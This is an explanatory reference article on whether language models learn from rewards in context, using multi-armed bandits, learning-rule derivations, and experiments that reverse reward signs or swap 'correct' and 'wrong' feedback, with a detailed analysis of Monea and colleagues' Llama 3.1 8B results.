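# Reversing reward signs in language-model bandit and sequential decision experiments

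## What is being tested when a language model's rewards are reversed?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A learner takes an action, receives a number scoring the result (the reward), and learns to take highly rewarded actions more often. In most systems the learner is a neural network, and learning changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning without changing the weights, using large language models, which are neural networks that generate text. They write the model's past actions and rewards into its prompt (the text it receives as input) and ask it to act again.

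Language models often do better when they are given a record of their past actions and rewards, but it is less clear that the rewards are the reason. An experimenter can test this by swapping high and low rewards in the record. A learner that goes by reward should then come to prefer the actions it used to avoid. The experiment tests whether language models do this, merely stop improving, or behave as before.

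### Bandits, regret and exploration

The simplest task for studying this is the multi-armed bandit. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the name to a gambler who faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. Each machine is an arm. In every round, the gambler pulls one arm and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid.

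*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) used a bandit task with only two arms, presented as planets where a space explorer might find gold. In one version, Planet X paid on 75% of visits and Planet Y on 25%, and each run lasted 100 visits. The explorer did not know these odds at the start. An explorer who knew them would visit X every time and expect 75 payouts.

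Regret measures the shortfall from that ideal. Slivkins defines it over $T$ rounds as

$$R(T) = \mu^{*} T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t),$$

where $\mu(a_t)$ is the average payoff of the arm chosen in round $t$ and $\mu^{*}$ is the average payoff of the best arm. On the two planets, every visit to Y adds 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 to regret. An explorer who tosses a fair coin each time can expect a regret of 25 after 100 visits, and one who only ever visits Y ends with 50. Because the formula uses average payoffs, an unlucky visit to X adds nothing.

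To keep regret low, the learner has to use some visits to find out which arm is better (exploration) rather than always choosing the arm that looks best so far (exploitation). Suppose the explorer visits each planet once and then settles on whichever gave a reward. In about 56% of cases, only X gives a reward, and the explorer settles on the better planet. In about 6%, only Y does, and the explorer settles on the wrong planet for good. In the remaining 38%, both do or neither does, so the two visits don't show which planet is better. More exploration makes a lasting mistake less likely, but half of the extra visits go to the poorer planet.

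A learner's policy is the rule it uses to assign a probability to each available action, given what it has observed. For example, "go to X nine times in ten" is a policy. Learning from reward means changing the policy, so reversing the rewards should change the policy.

### From one choice to many

In a contextual bandit, the learner receives some information at the start of each round, and the best arm depends on that information. Slivkins gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor, knowing roughly where the visitor lives. No single headline is best for everyone, so the learner needs a policy that maps kinds of visitor to headlines.

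In a bandit problem, actions do not affect later situations. For example, today's headline does not change who visits tomorrow. The standard model for tasks where actions do affect later situations is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule for which state comes next. A complete attempt at the task is an episode, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory.

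*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses both single-action and sequential tasks. In its coding tasks, the model writes a whole program as a single action, and the reward is the share of automatic tests that the program passes. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary-school science, the model issues a series of commands, such as moving to the kitchen or focusing on a metal fork. Any of these commands could have caused a poor total reward, and the model has to work out which. This problem, called credit assignment, makes both true and reversed rewards harder to act on than they would be after a single action, such as a button press.

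Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, say that a decision-making agent must generalize to new inputs, explore, and plan for long-term effects. They chose bandits because a bandit isolates exploration from the other two abilities, and because an agent that cannot handle a bandit is unlikely to succeed in harder settings. A two-armed bandit also suits reversal experiments, because an agent that moves away from one arm must move towards the other.

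### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text, so the experimenter has to turn the game into writing. A prompt in the manner of Wang and colleagues, shortened and reworded here, looks like this:

> You are exploring space and want to bring home as much gold as possible. On each trip you may go to Planet X or Planet Y. Use what happened on earlier trips to decide.
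>
> Trip 1: Planet X, 100 coins.
> Trip 2: Planet X, no coins.
> Trip 3: Planet Y, no coins.
>
> Where do you go on trip 4? Answer X or Y.

The model answers with a letter. A separate program draws the payoff at the right odds, adds a line to the list, and sends the longer prompt back for trip 5. Wang and colleagues limited the answer to a single token, the small unit of text that models write in, and counted anything other than X or Y as a visit that found nothing.

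Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 32 prompt designs for the same underlying game. The prompt cast the model either as someone pressing buttons or as a system choosing advertisements, and gave it either the full list of past rounds or just a count and an average for each arm. The designs also varied whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, whether the model could reason in writing first, and whether it named one arm or gave a probability for each. A model given averages only has to compare a few numbers, but one given a long list has to do the tallying itself, so its failure to respond to reversed rewards could be a failure of arithmetic.

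Sign reversal means replacing each reward $r$ with $c - r$, where $c$ is a constant. With $c$ = 100 coins, the rewards from the three trips above would become 0, 100 and 100. In the true record, X has averaged 50 coins a visit and Y nothing. In the reversed record, X still averages 50 but Y averages 100, so Y looks better. X is still the richer planet, though, and the experimenter usually keeps scoring the model by the true payoffs, so a model that faithfully follows the reversed rewards will score worse for it.

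One answer to one such prompt would be weak evidence, because a sensible learner that had tried Y only once might pick it even from the true record. Payoffs are random and early luck shapes later choices, so tendencies only show up over many runs. Wang and colleagues ran each condition 200 times for this sort of reason.

### Learning without changing the weights

The model's weights don't change during this procedure, so anything it learns between trip 1 and trip 100 has to come from the prompt. If the experimenter deleted the list, the model would lose whatever it had learned from it.

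The best-known form of this is in-context learning from labelled examples. The prompt contains a few inputs with their correct answers, then a new input for the model to answer. In in-context reinforcement learning, the prompt contains the model's own attempts and the rewards they earned instead of the correct answers.

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, tested both labels and rewards on the same datasets. One dataset, Banking77, consists of customer messages to a bank, each in one of 77 categories. In the labelled version, the prompt might show a question about a card's PIN together with its category, "get physical card". In the reward version, the model guesses the category, and the next line of the prompt gives feedback. When it answers "declined transfer" to a complaint about a refused transfer, the feedback is praise and confirmation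 that the answer is correct. When it answers "verify top up" to a question about changing a PIN, the feedback is that the answer is wrong and that the model can do better. The reward version is a contextual bandit with 77 arms, and regret is the number of wrong answers so far.

The two prompts carry very different amounts of information, though they look alike. A correct label shows which of the 77 categories is right and that the other 76 are wrong. Slivkins would call this full feedback, as when an investor who bought one stock can look up how every other stock did that day. The feedback "wrong" rules out one category and leaves 76 possible. In their main experiments, Monea and colleagues did not give the model the list of categories, so it had to produce a right answer itself before the prompt could contain one.

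The term "in-context reinforcement learning" refers to a hypothesis, described by Moeini and colleagues, that a network runs some reinforcement-learning algorithm over the history in its input while producing an output. They credit the name to Laskin and colleagues, who trained networks on the learning histories of other algorithms. Moeini and colleagues define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include imitation learning, in which a learner copies behaviour it has seen, so a model that improved by copying its earlier attempts might well qualify. The reversal experiments test the narrower question of whether the rewards steer the model's choices.

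### Why a rising score is not enough

When a model's score rises as past attempts and rewards accumulate in its prompt, *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) treats the rise as part of a "duck test" for reinforcement learning. But the attempts alone could also raise the score, because even without the rewards the model can learn from them what the inputs are about, what form an answer takes, and which answers are possible.

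In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models prompts with 16 labelled examples each, drawn from classification and multiple-choice datasets, and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points and usually stayed well above the models' performance without examples. When every label was wrong, three of the four set-ups still kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples, but performance in the fourth dropped by nearly 10%.

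Other changes lowered scores more. Swapping the example inputs for unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. So the examples helped largely by showing what sort of text to expect and which labels were available.

Random labels contain no rule to learn, whereas flipped labels follow a consistent one. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) draws this distinction and finds that every model tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, benefited from flipped examples on tasks such as sorting hateful from non-hateful text. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) could eventually adopt an inverted labelling but smaller ones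 could not. These findings may be compatible, since a model can benefit from flipped examples without fully adopting the new labelling. Indifference to random labels does not show that a model is indifferent to reversed ones, or that it cannot learn how inputs and labels are paired.

The same issue comes up when the model learns from its own attempts. Monea and colleagues ran a version of their experiment without rewards, in which each past attempt had a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any given prompt. Accuracy still rose from 17.2% to 30.8% on Banking77, and from 24.6% to 38.8% on CLINC150, a similar dataset with 150 categories. They describe these gains as negligible, but an improvement of about 14 points seems too large for that description. Rewards clearly helped further, with accuracy reaching 45.8% and 58.2% when the prompt included both "correct" and "wrong" feedback. But about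 half of the Banking77 rise from 17.2% to 45.8% also occurred without rewards, so the whole rise can't be attributed to learning from reward.

The results also depend on how the experimenter assembles the prompt. When Monea and colleagues put every past attempt into the prompt without rewards, accuracy fell, to 3.4% on Banking77. When they replaced the category names with meaningless codes such as "label5", the model did not improve without rewards. This fits the explanation based on possible answers, because a model can learn what the bank's categories sound like from past guesses such as "declined transfer" but cannot match a new message against arbitrary codes.

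### Three possible outcomes

Kwon and colleagues ask whether a model that improves from attempts and rewards in its prompt is doing reinforcement learning or in-context learning. Reversing the rewards helps answer this because better attempts then receive lower rewards, while the attempts stay in the prompt, along with everything they reveal about topic, format and possible answers.

In a hypothetical task with two possible answers, a model picks the better one 60% of the time with no history and 80% of the time after a history with true rewards. An experimenter then reverses the rewards.

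- If the model picks the better answer about 60% of the time, there is no improvement. The reversed history has done it no good, but has not turned it towards the worse answer either.
- If the figure stays near 80%, the model is indifferent to the sign. Something in the history helps, and it is not whether the numbers are high or low.
- If the figure drops well below 60%, towards 40%, the model has reversed its choices. It now prefers what it used to avoid, as a reinforcement learner should.

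A lack of improvement and a reversal are easy to confuse, because both leave the score lower than with true rewards. The drop from 80% to 60% shows that the rewards matter, but not that the model treats a low reward as a reason to do something else. A history with high rewards for bad answers might just be less useful to it. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs the score with no history, and preferably also the score with the same attempts but no rewards, since the attempts alone can change the score.

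Not every task can show all of these outcomes equally well. On the two planets, the names give no clue to the odds, so a model that ignored the rewards could not find the richer planet, and its indifference would look like a failure to learn even from true rewards. A model can ignore the rewards and still raise its score only where the text hints at the answer, as in coding or sorting bank messages. With 77 categories, though, a reversal is hard to see in the accuracy. A model that starts at 17% has little room to fall, and a wrong answer might be one that the reversed feedback had rewarded or another bad guess.

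Different behaviors can also produce the same average. In the example with two answers, a model that ignored the sign on half of the problems and fully reversed on the other half would score 80% on the first half and 40% on the second. Its average would be 60%, the same as if reversed rewards had no effect on it. Distinguishing the two cases would require looking at the individual choices.

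## How should a reinforcement learner respond to each kind of reversal?

Whether a model should reverse its choices depends on what the experimenter changed. If the experimenter negates the rewards, the model should learn to avoid the arm it previously preferred. Renaming the arms should not have this effect, because each arm's rewards stay the same under its new name. People use "flipping" for both changes, and for several others that call for different responses.

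| Change | Example | What a learner that follows reward should do |
|---|---|---|
| Negate the numbers | 1 becomes −1, and 0 stays 0 | Prefer what it used to avoid |
| Reflect the numbers within their range | 1 becomes 0, and 0 becomes 1 | Prefer what it used to avoid |
| Swap the words for success and failure | "correct" becomes "wrong", and vice versa | Prefer what it used to avoid, if it takes the words in their usual sense |
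| Rename the actions | Planet X and Planet Y trade names throughout | Choose the same planet under its new name |
| Randomize the rewards | Each reward becomes a random draw from the rewards seen so far | Show no consistent preference for the better arm |
| Remove the rewards | "Trip 1: Planet X." | Choose as it would have before seeing any rewards |
| Swap the payoffs midway | After trip 50, X pays 25% of the time and Y 75% | Stay with X at first, then move to Y |

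Negation and reflection are sign reversals that replace each reward $r$ with $c - r$. In negation, $c = 0$, and in reflection, $c = r_{\max} + r_{\min}$, the highest possible reward plus the lowest. Kwon and colleagues use reflection, so a program that passed 20% of its tests appears in the prompt with a score of 80%. Negation would have given it a pass rate of −20%, which a model might take for a mistake. If the original rewards are −1 and 1, the two reversals are identical.

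Swapping the feedback words reverses the sign of the reward only if the prompt doesn't explain the swap. If the instructions state that "wrong" now marks a success, the payoffs are the same under different labels, and a learner that follows reward should behave as before. Likewise, if the prompt presents the negated rewards as costs to minimize, the arm marked −1 is still the one to choose.

In tasks with several steps, the result also depends on whether the experimenter reverses the reward of each step or the total for the attempt. Suppose one attempt earns 4 points over 20 steps and another earns 1 point over 5 steps. Replacing each step's reward $r$ with $1 - r$ gives totals of 16 and 4, so the first attempt still scores higher. Kwon and colleagues avoid this problem by reflecting the total.

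### A learner that corrects its estimates

To predict more than the direction of the change, we need a specific learner. A common choice keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each arm pays and corrects it after every reward. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first developed to describe conditioning:

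$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q).$$

The prediction error, $r - Q$, is the reward received minus the reward expected. The learner changes its estimate by a fraction of that error, called the learning rate $\alpha$, which is between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a learner that expected 0.4 and received 1 would raise its estimate to 0.7. The estimate for the other arm doesn't change.

The learner also needs a way to turn estimates into choices. With two arms, the softmax rule gives arm A the probability

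$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_A}}{e^{\beta Q_A} + e^{\beta Q_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (Q_A - Q_B)}}.$$

The slope $\beta$ sets how strongly the learner favours the arm with the higher estimate. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always takes the arm that looks better.

A learner with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 3$ and starting estimates of 0 tries A, which gives a reward of 1, and then B, which gives 0. Its estimate for A rises to 0.5 and its estimate for B stays at 0, so $P(A) = 1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. If the experimenter negates the rewards, A gives −1 and B still gives 0. The estimate for A then falls from 0 to −0.5, and $P(A)$ is about 0.18.

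The same rule predicts a slower response when the rewards swap midway. Suppose the learner expects 1 from A and 0 from B, so that $P(A)$ is about 0.95, and A then stops giving rewards. After three unrewarded choices of A, the learner's estimate for A falls to 0.125 and $P(A)$ to about 0.59. Further failures at A only bring $P(A)$ closer to one half. The learner comes to prefer B only after trying it and receiving a reward.

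### Why the preferences mirror exactly

The symmetry between 0.82 and 0.18 is not a coincidence. Consider two copies of the learner with the same history of choices, one seeing each reward $r$ and the other seeing $c - r$. Suppose that at some point the second copy's estimate for an arm is $c - Q$, where $Q$ is the first copy's estimate. After the next reward from that arm, the second copy's estimate becomes

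$$(c - Q) + \alpha \big[(c - r) - (c - Q)\big] = c - \big[Q + \alpha (r - Q)\big].$$

The expression in the last pair of brackets is the first copy's new estimate, so if the relation holds before a reward, it also holds afterward. It continues to hold for the unchosen arm because neither copy changes its estimate for that arm. Both copies start from the same value $Q_0$, so the relation holds at the start exactly when $Q_0 = c - Q_0$, which means $Q_0 = c/2$.

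Under these conditions $Q_A - Q_B$ changes sign but keeps its size, so the reversed copy chooses A exactly as often as the original would have chosen B. With more than two arms, the ranking still reverses, but the choice probabilities are no longer simply swapped between arms.

The proof still holds if the learning rate changes over time, as long as the rate depends on the number of pulls and not on whether the surprise was good or bad. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) shows that Bayesian inference, the statistically ideal way to update beliefs about the arms, corresponds to a learner of this kind whose learning rate falls roughly as one over the number of pulls.

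### Where real learners depart from the mirror

The starting value is the easiest condition to break. If a learner starts from $Q_0$ and has tried A $n_A$ times and B $n_B$ times, the difference between its estimates under reversed rewards is

$$-(Q_A - Q_B) + (2Q_0 - c)\big[(1-\alpha)^{n_A} - (1-\alpha)^{n_B}\big].$$

The second term disappears if $Q_0 = c/2$ or if the learner has tried both arms equally often. Otherwise it can be large. For example, a learner that starts with $Q_0 = 0$ and has tried only A, which paid 1, chooses A with probability 0.82. Negation reverses this preference, lowering the probability to 0.18. Reflection only makes the learner indifferent, with a probability of 0.5, because A has now paid 0, which is what the learner expects from B.

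*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains that adding a positive constant to every reward has the same effect as lowering the learner's starting estimates, so the learner sticks to what it has tried. Subtracting a constant makes it explore. Neither change affects which policy is best, and nor does multiplying the rewards by a positive number, but multiplying them by −1 does. Swapping rewards of 0 and 1 amounts to negating them and then adding 1, so it reverses the learner's preferences and also makes it more cautious about untried arms.

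Starting values fade slowly when the learning rate is low. After five visits to an arm, the starting value still has 59% of the weight in the estimate if $\alpha$ is 0.1, but only 3% if $\alpha$ is 0.5. Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla–Wagner and softmax rules to language models, with all values starting at zero, and estimated typical learning rates between 0.09 and 0.33. If those estimates are roughly right, a short history may not be enough to remove the effect of a model's starting values.

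Negation fails for other learners, such as win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats an action after a win and switches after a loss. *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* counts any reward above zero as a win and anything else as a loss. After reflection, a learner that follows this rule strictly swaps its stays and shifts. After negation, it receives only −1 and 0, treats both as losses, and alternates between the arms forever. It would pick the better arm half the time, which an experimenter could easily mistake for insensitivity to the rewards.

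Forgetting also affects how a learner should respond. In the basic model from *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026), the value of an unchosen arm decays towards zero. Negation gives an exact mirror in that model, but reflection does not, because zero is not a neutral point when rewards run from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues also note that some researchers code an unrewarded choice as −1 rather than 0. An experimenter who doesn't know how a model treats zero would benefit from running both negation and reflection.

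#### Good surprises and bad surprises

Many learners respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) models this with two learning rates, $\alpha_+$ for positive prediction errors and $\alpha_-$ for negative ones. Reversing the rewards turns good surprises into bad ones, so the learner applies a different rate to the same event. Suppose $\alpha_+ = 0.5$ and $\alpha_- = 0.1$, all value estimates start at 0, and the learner tries only A, once. If A gives a reward of 1, the learner then chooses it with probability 0.82. If A gives −1, the probability is 0.43, whereas it would be 0.18 if both rates were 0.5. The learner follows reward in both cases, but its probability of choosing A rises 32 percentage points from 0.5 after the positive reward and falls only 7 after the negative one.

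Such a bias can be useful. Hoxha and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 learners over 200 generations, removing the least accurate 5% each generation and giving the most accurate 5% two descendants each. Selection favoured faster learning from good surprises in every stable environment they tried except the richest, where the arms gave rewards 45% and 95% of the time. In that environment, 64% of the simulations favoured faster learning from bad surprises. They explain that learners generally do better by learning more from the rarer outcome.

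The poorest environment had arms that gave a reward 5% and 55% of the time. Reflecting the rewards changes these probabilities to 95% and 45%, which are those of the richest environment. A learner well adapted to the original task may therefore be poorly adapted to the reversed one. Arms with reward probabilities of 25% and 75% avoid this problem, because reflection only swaps their probabilities.

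Unequal fitted learning rates do not necessarily mean that a learner is biased. *Bias or Optimality?* fitted a model with constant learning rates to choices generated by an unbiased Bayesian learner, and the fit produced different rates for good and bad surprises. This happened because the model did not account for the fall in the learner's rate over time.

#### Habit and history

A learner may repeat an action partly out of habit, regardless of reward. Wilson and Collins describe a "choice kernel", a running measure of how often the learner has recently chosen each arm, which can be added to the reward estimates before the softmax. Reversing the rewards does not change the kernel. If the habit is strong enough, the learner will keep choosing its usual arm under reversed rewards, but less often.

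So far both copies of the learner have had the same history, but in a live run their histories soon differ. The copy with reversed rewards starts choosing the arm that looks better to it and gathers most of its later evidence from that arm. In a coding task, a model that responds to reflected scores would write worse programs, which then enter its prompt and may serve as worse examples. A fall in its score would combine its response to the rewards with the effect of those examples. Kwon and colleagues therefore added an experiment in which the model sees the same five attempts in every condition and only the rewards differ.

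Fixed records raise a separate difficulty, which was found in conventional reinforcement learning. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) studied offline learners, which train on a fixed log of past behaviour and can't try anything new. On some logs, learners trained on negated rewards performed well by the true rewards, and occasionally better than learners trained on the true rewards. Training on zero or random rewards also worked.

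A small grid world shows how this can happen. The true reward is 1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Logged attempts that touched the lava ended early, while those that reached the key could continue indefinitely. Offline learners are usually pessimistic about situations missing from the log, so this one assumed the worst about what would have happened after a short attempt ended. It headed for the key whichever rewards it had trained on, because the logged attempts that reached the key lasted longest. A learner that simply imitated the log failed at the task.

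Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 learners, using five algorithms. The effect was strong in tasks where longer attempts were also better, such as one with a simulated hopping robot whose attempt ends when it falls. It was weaker where the log mixed several kinds of behaviour, and there wrong rewards generally gave worse results than true ones. In a running task where every attempt lasted 1,000 steps, learners given wrong rewards mostly did no better than if they had copied the log.

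A prompt containing past attempts is also a fixed log. If all the attempts are fairly competent, a pessimistic reinforcement learner might stay close to them even under negated rewards, and so fail to reverse. Language models may not be pessimistic in this sense, but the possibility that they are makes a failure to reverse in a long text game weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than a failure in a bandit. In a two-armed bandit whose record covers both arms, staying close to the record doesn't favour either arm.

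### Why tasks with many answers are lopsided

The mirror result concerns estimates and preferences, but experimenters often measure accuracy instead. The difference is small with two options and large with 77, as in the bank-message task that Monea and colleagues used. With true rewards, only one answer to each message earns a reward, so a learner guessing uniformly would be rewarded 1.3% of the time. After inversion, the other 76 answers earn a reward, and the same learner would be rewarded 98.7% of the time.

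Inversion therefore makes the task very easy, because the learner only has to avoid the correct answer and nearly any first guess will be rewarded. If the learner follows the inverted rewards, its accuracy should fall towards zero, but an accuracy that starts low can fall much less than it can rise.

The asymmetry remains even when the two rewards change the estimate by equal and opposite amounts. If the softmax learner from before has 77 answers, all with estimates of 0, it picks the right one 1.3% of the time. A reward of +1 for that answer raises its estimate to 0.5 and its probability to 5.6%, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. A reward of −1 instead lowers the estimate to −0.5 and the probability to 0.3%, a loss of one point.

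Coding tasks have a similar problem. Good programs are hard to write, but a program that fails every test is easy to write and earns the highest possible score under reflected rewards. A model that understood the reflected scores and pursued them could reach the maximum on its next attempt. A task with two equally plausible answers allows a fairer comparison between learning from true rewards and learning from reversed ones.

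### Measuring the size of a reversal

Different experiments use different tasks and scales, so comparing them requires a common measure. The reversal ratio is this reference's own measure, not an established one:

$$\text{reversal ratio} = \frac{N - R}{T - N}.$$

Here $T$ is the result with true rewards, $R$ with reversed rewards, and $N$ without rewards. In the earlier example, $N$ is 60% and $T$ is 80%. If $R$ is 40%, the ratio is 1, which is a mirror response. If $R$ is 60%, the ratio is 0, so reversed rewards have the same effect as no rewards. If $R$ is 80%, the ratio is −1, so reversed rewards help as much as true ones.

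Li and colleagues propose a related measure for offline learning, which compares the best achievable result with the worst result from zero, random or negated rewards. It is meant to show how far a log favours good behaviour regardless of reward. Because it combines the three kinds of wrong reward into one figure, it can't distinguish a learner that stops improving from one that reverses.

The reversal ratio has several weaknesses. One is that it can't always reach 1, because accuracy can't fall below zero. When Monea and colleagues put every past attempt at the bank task into the prompt, accuracy ended at 18.4% with true rewards and 3.4% without rewards. A mirror response would have required an accuracy of −11.6%, and even a model that got every answer wrong would have had a ratio of only 0.23. A ratio of 1 was possible in their version with a random tenth of the attempts in each prompt.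 Accuracy there was 45.8% with true rewards and 30.8% without, so a mirror response would have meant an accuracy of 15.8%.

The ratio also becomes unstable when true rewards barely help. It is 1 if the results are 61% with true rewards, 60% without rewards and 59% with reversed rewards. If the true-reward result had by chance been 60.5%, the ratio would be 2, and at 59.5% it would be −2. A model that ignores rewards has no meaningful ratio, since both differences are zero apart from noise. The ratio is worth computing only when true rewards clearly improve on no rewards.

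A ratio other than 1 doesn't prove that the model weighs good and bad rewards differently. Suppose habit makes a learner choose the better arm 73% of the time without rewards. True rewards of the size used earlier raise this to 92%, and reversed rewards lower it to 38%. The fall is 1.8 times the rise because probabilities near 100% have little room to increase, even though both kinds of reward moved the learner's underlying preference by equal amounts. Where an experiment reports choice probabilities, comparing log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing an arm to the probability of not choosing it) removes this distortion.

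### What a clean test needs

The central requirement is a set of prompts with identical histories, in which the same attempts appear in the same order and only the rewards differ:

- True rewards show whether the model can use the record as intended.
- Reversed rewards show whether its choices change direction.
- Random rewards show what happens when the numbers are present but uninformative. The experimenter should draw them several times, since one draw may favour an arm by luck.
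- Absent rewards show what the attempts contribute by themselves.

A useful fifth condition is the no-history baseline, the model's performance with no past attempts in its prompt. Kwon and colleagues expect a reinforcement learner with flipped rewards to fall to this baseline or below it. An exact mirror would normally put the learner below the baseline, but one that starts at zero and sees reflected rewards may well fall only to the baseline, as in the example where only A had been tried. For the simple learner, histories with equal numbers of tries on both arms remove that ambiguity.

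The experimenter also has to control for preferences for an arm's name or position, which can look like learning. Wang and colleagues found that language models almost always chose Planet X first. Even when both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, Gemini 2.5 at its least random setting chose X on 61% of visits. If X is also the more rewarding planet, this bias looks like learning under true rewards and like resistance under reversed ones. Making Y the more rewarding planet in half of the runs cancels out the bias.

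The order of filtering and inversion also matters. Monea and colleagues got their best results by keeping only attempts that had earned a positive reward. If an experimenter inverts the rewards before applying such a filter, the prompt will contain wrong answers marked "correct", whereas inverting them afterwards leaves right answers marked "wrong". The filter should therefore use the true rewards in every condition.

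A more precise test reverses the reward of only one attempt. Kwon and colleagues do this with the best and the worst attempt in the record, and measure how likely the model is to produce that attempt again. A learner that follows reward should become less likely to repeat the best attempt once it has the lowest score, and more likely to repeat the worst attempt once it has the highest. This measure works even when average accuracy cannot fall any further.

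## Do models pick wrong answers when "correct" and "wrong" feedback are swapped?

In the most direct test, Llama 3.1 8B did not shift towards wrong answers. Monea and colleagues swapped "correct" and "wrong" feedback while the model sorted customer messages into categories. If the model had learned to seek "correct" feedback, its accuracy would have moved towards zero. Instead, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 28.2% on Banking77 and from 24.6% to 44.8% on CLINC150.

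It is harder to say whether the model failed to learn from reward, because the prompt also included an instruction to answer correctly, which conflicts with the swapped feedback.

### From labelled messages to a bandit

Monea and colleagues turned five classification datasets into contextual bandits by hiding the right category and telling the model only whether its guess was right. Three of the datasets, Banking77, CLINC150 and NLU, contain user requests. The other two are versions of TREC, a set of questions sorted by type of answer. The coarse version has six categories, such as "human" and "location", and the fine version has 50, such as "city" and "country".

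The model gets its reward as a sentence instead of a number, which probably makes the feedback easier to understand. But unlike a reward of 0, "wrong" is a factual claim about the answer, and swapping the feedback makes that claim false.

In each round, a program compares the model's answer with the hidden category and stores the message, answer and feedback for use in later prompts. The code that Monea and colleagues published runs for 10,000 rounds on Banking77 and CLINC150, and 5,000 on TREC. Every 500 rounds, it measures the model's accuracy on a set of test messages, which contains 500 messages in the Banking77 runs.

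The three main methods differ in which past attempts go into the prompt and how randomly the model answers:

| Method | Past attempts in the prompt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | All of them, as far as they fit | 1 |
| Naive+ | Only those that earned a positive reward | 2 |
| Stochastic | A random tenth of those that earned a positive reward | 1 |

Temperature controls how random the model's output is. At temperature 1, the model samples each token with the probability it assigns to that token. Temperature 2 flattens those probabilities, so a token that was nine times as likely as another becomes three times as likely.

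Naive does little to encourage exploration. Its prompt changes by only one attempt per round, so the model may keep giving the same answers. Naive+ adds variety through the higher temperature, and Stochastic adds it by changing the prompt. For example, if the model has answered 400 of its first 1,000 messages correctly, Naive+ tries to include all 400 in the next prompt. Stochastic includes about 40 and draws a new sample for the next message.

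In Naive+ and Stochastic, the program uses the rewards to filter out wrong answers, so the prompt contains only right ones. A model could improve by copying these examples even if the praise had no effect on it. A test of whether the model itself distinguishes "correct" from "wrong" needs both right and wrong attempts in the prompt.

### What happened when the feedback changed

Monea and colleagues therefore also ran Stochastic with both kinds of feedback in the prompt, and compared this with no feedback and with swapped feedback. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

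| Condition | Banking77 accuracy | CLINC150 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No past attempts | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Attempts with true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Attempts without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Attempts with swapped feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |

Swapping the feedback lowered the model's accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on Banking77 and 13.4 on CLINC150, but the model did not reverse its choices. With swapped feedback, its accuracy was about the same as with no feedback on Banking77 and somewhat higher on CLINC150.

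Monea and colleagues also call the gains under swapped feedback negligible, but accuracy rose by 11 points on Banking77 and by 20 on CLINC150, where it nearly doubled. With 500 test messages, the sampling error in such a difference is about 3 points, so both gains are far too large to come from the choice of test messages.

The reversal ratio, which is 1 for a mirror response and 0 when reversed rewards act like no rewards, is

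$$\frac{30.8 - 28.2}{45.8 - 30.8} \approx 0.17$$

on Banking77 and

$$\frac{38.8 - 44.8}{58.2 - 38.8} \approx -0.31$$

on CLINC150. Computing the ratios from log-odds instead hardly changes them (0.20 and −0.31). The model finished 12 points above the accuracy of a mirror response on Banking77, and 25 points above it on CLINC150.

The 0.17 rests on a difference of 2.6 points, which is within the sampling error, so it is probably not a sign of a weak reversal. Over the whole Banking77 run, the model also made slightly fewer mistakes with swapped feedback (7,047) than without feedback (7,132). If it had been learning to avoid right answers, it should have made many more mistakes with swapped feedback.

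On CLINC150 the gap is larger, at 6,555 mistakes without feedback and 5,865 with swapped feedback. Luck in individual rounds would rarely produce a difference of 690, but the rounds are not independent, because a few lucky early guesses can enter many later prompts and help for thousands of rounds. The published commands for the main experiments use a single random seed, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs. Several more runs would be needed to establish that swapped feedback helps more than no feedback.

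A drop in accuracy would not be enough to prove a reversal. Naive's accuracy fell to 3.4% on Banking77 without feedback, and since that prompt contained no rewards, something else must have lowered it. The model may have got stuck repeating a few categories. An experimenter who had swapped the feedback and seen only the 3.4% could easily have mistaken it for a reversal.

### Scoring the model by the feedback it received

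Accuracy measures success on the original task. But for a learner whose goal is to be told "correct", each wrong answer in the swapped runs is a success.

The model got worse at earning reward under swapped feedback. With no history, it got 17.2% of the Banking77 messages right, so swapped feedback would have labeled the other 82.8% of its answers "correct". By the end, only 71.8% of its answers earned that label. On CLINC150, the share fell from 75.4% to 55.2%.

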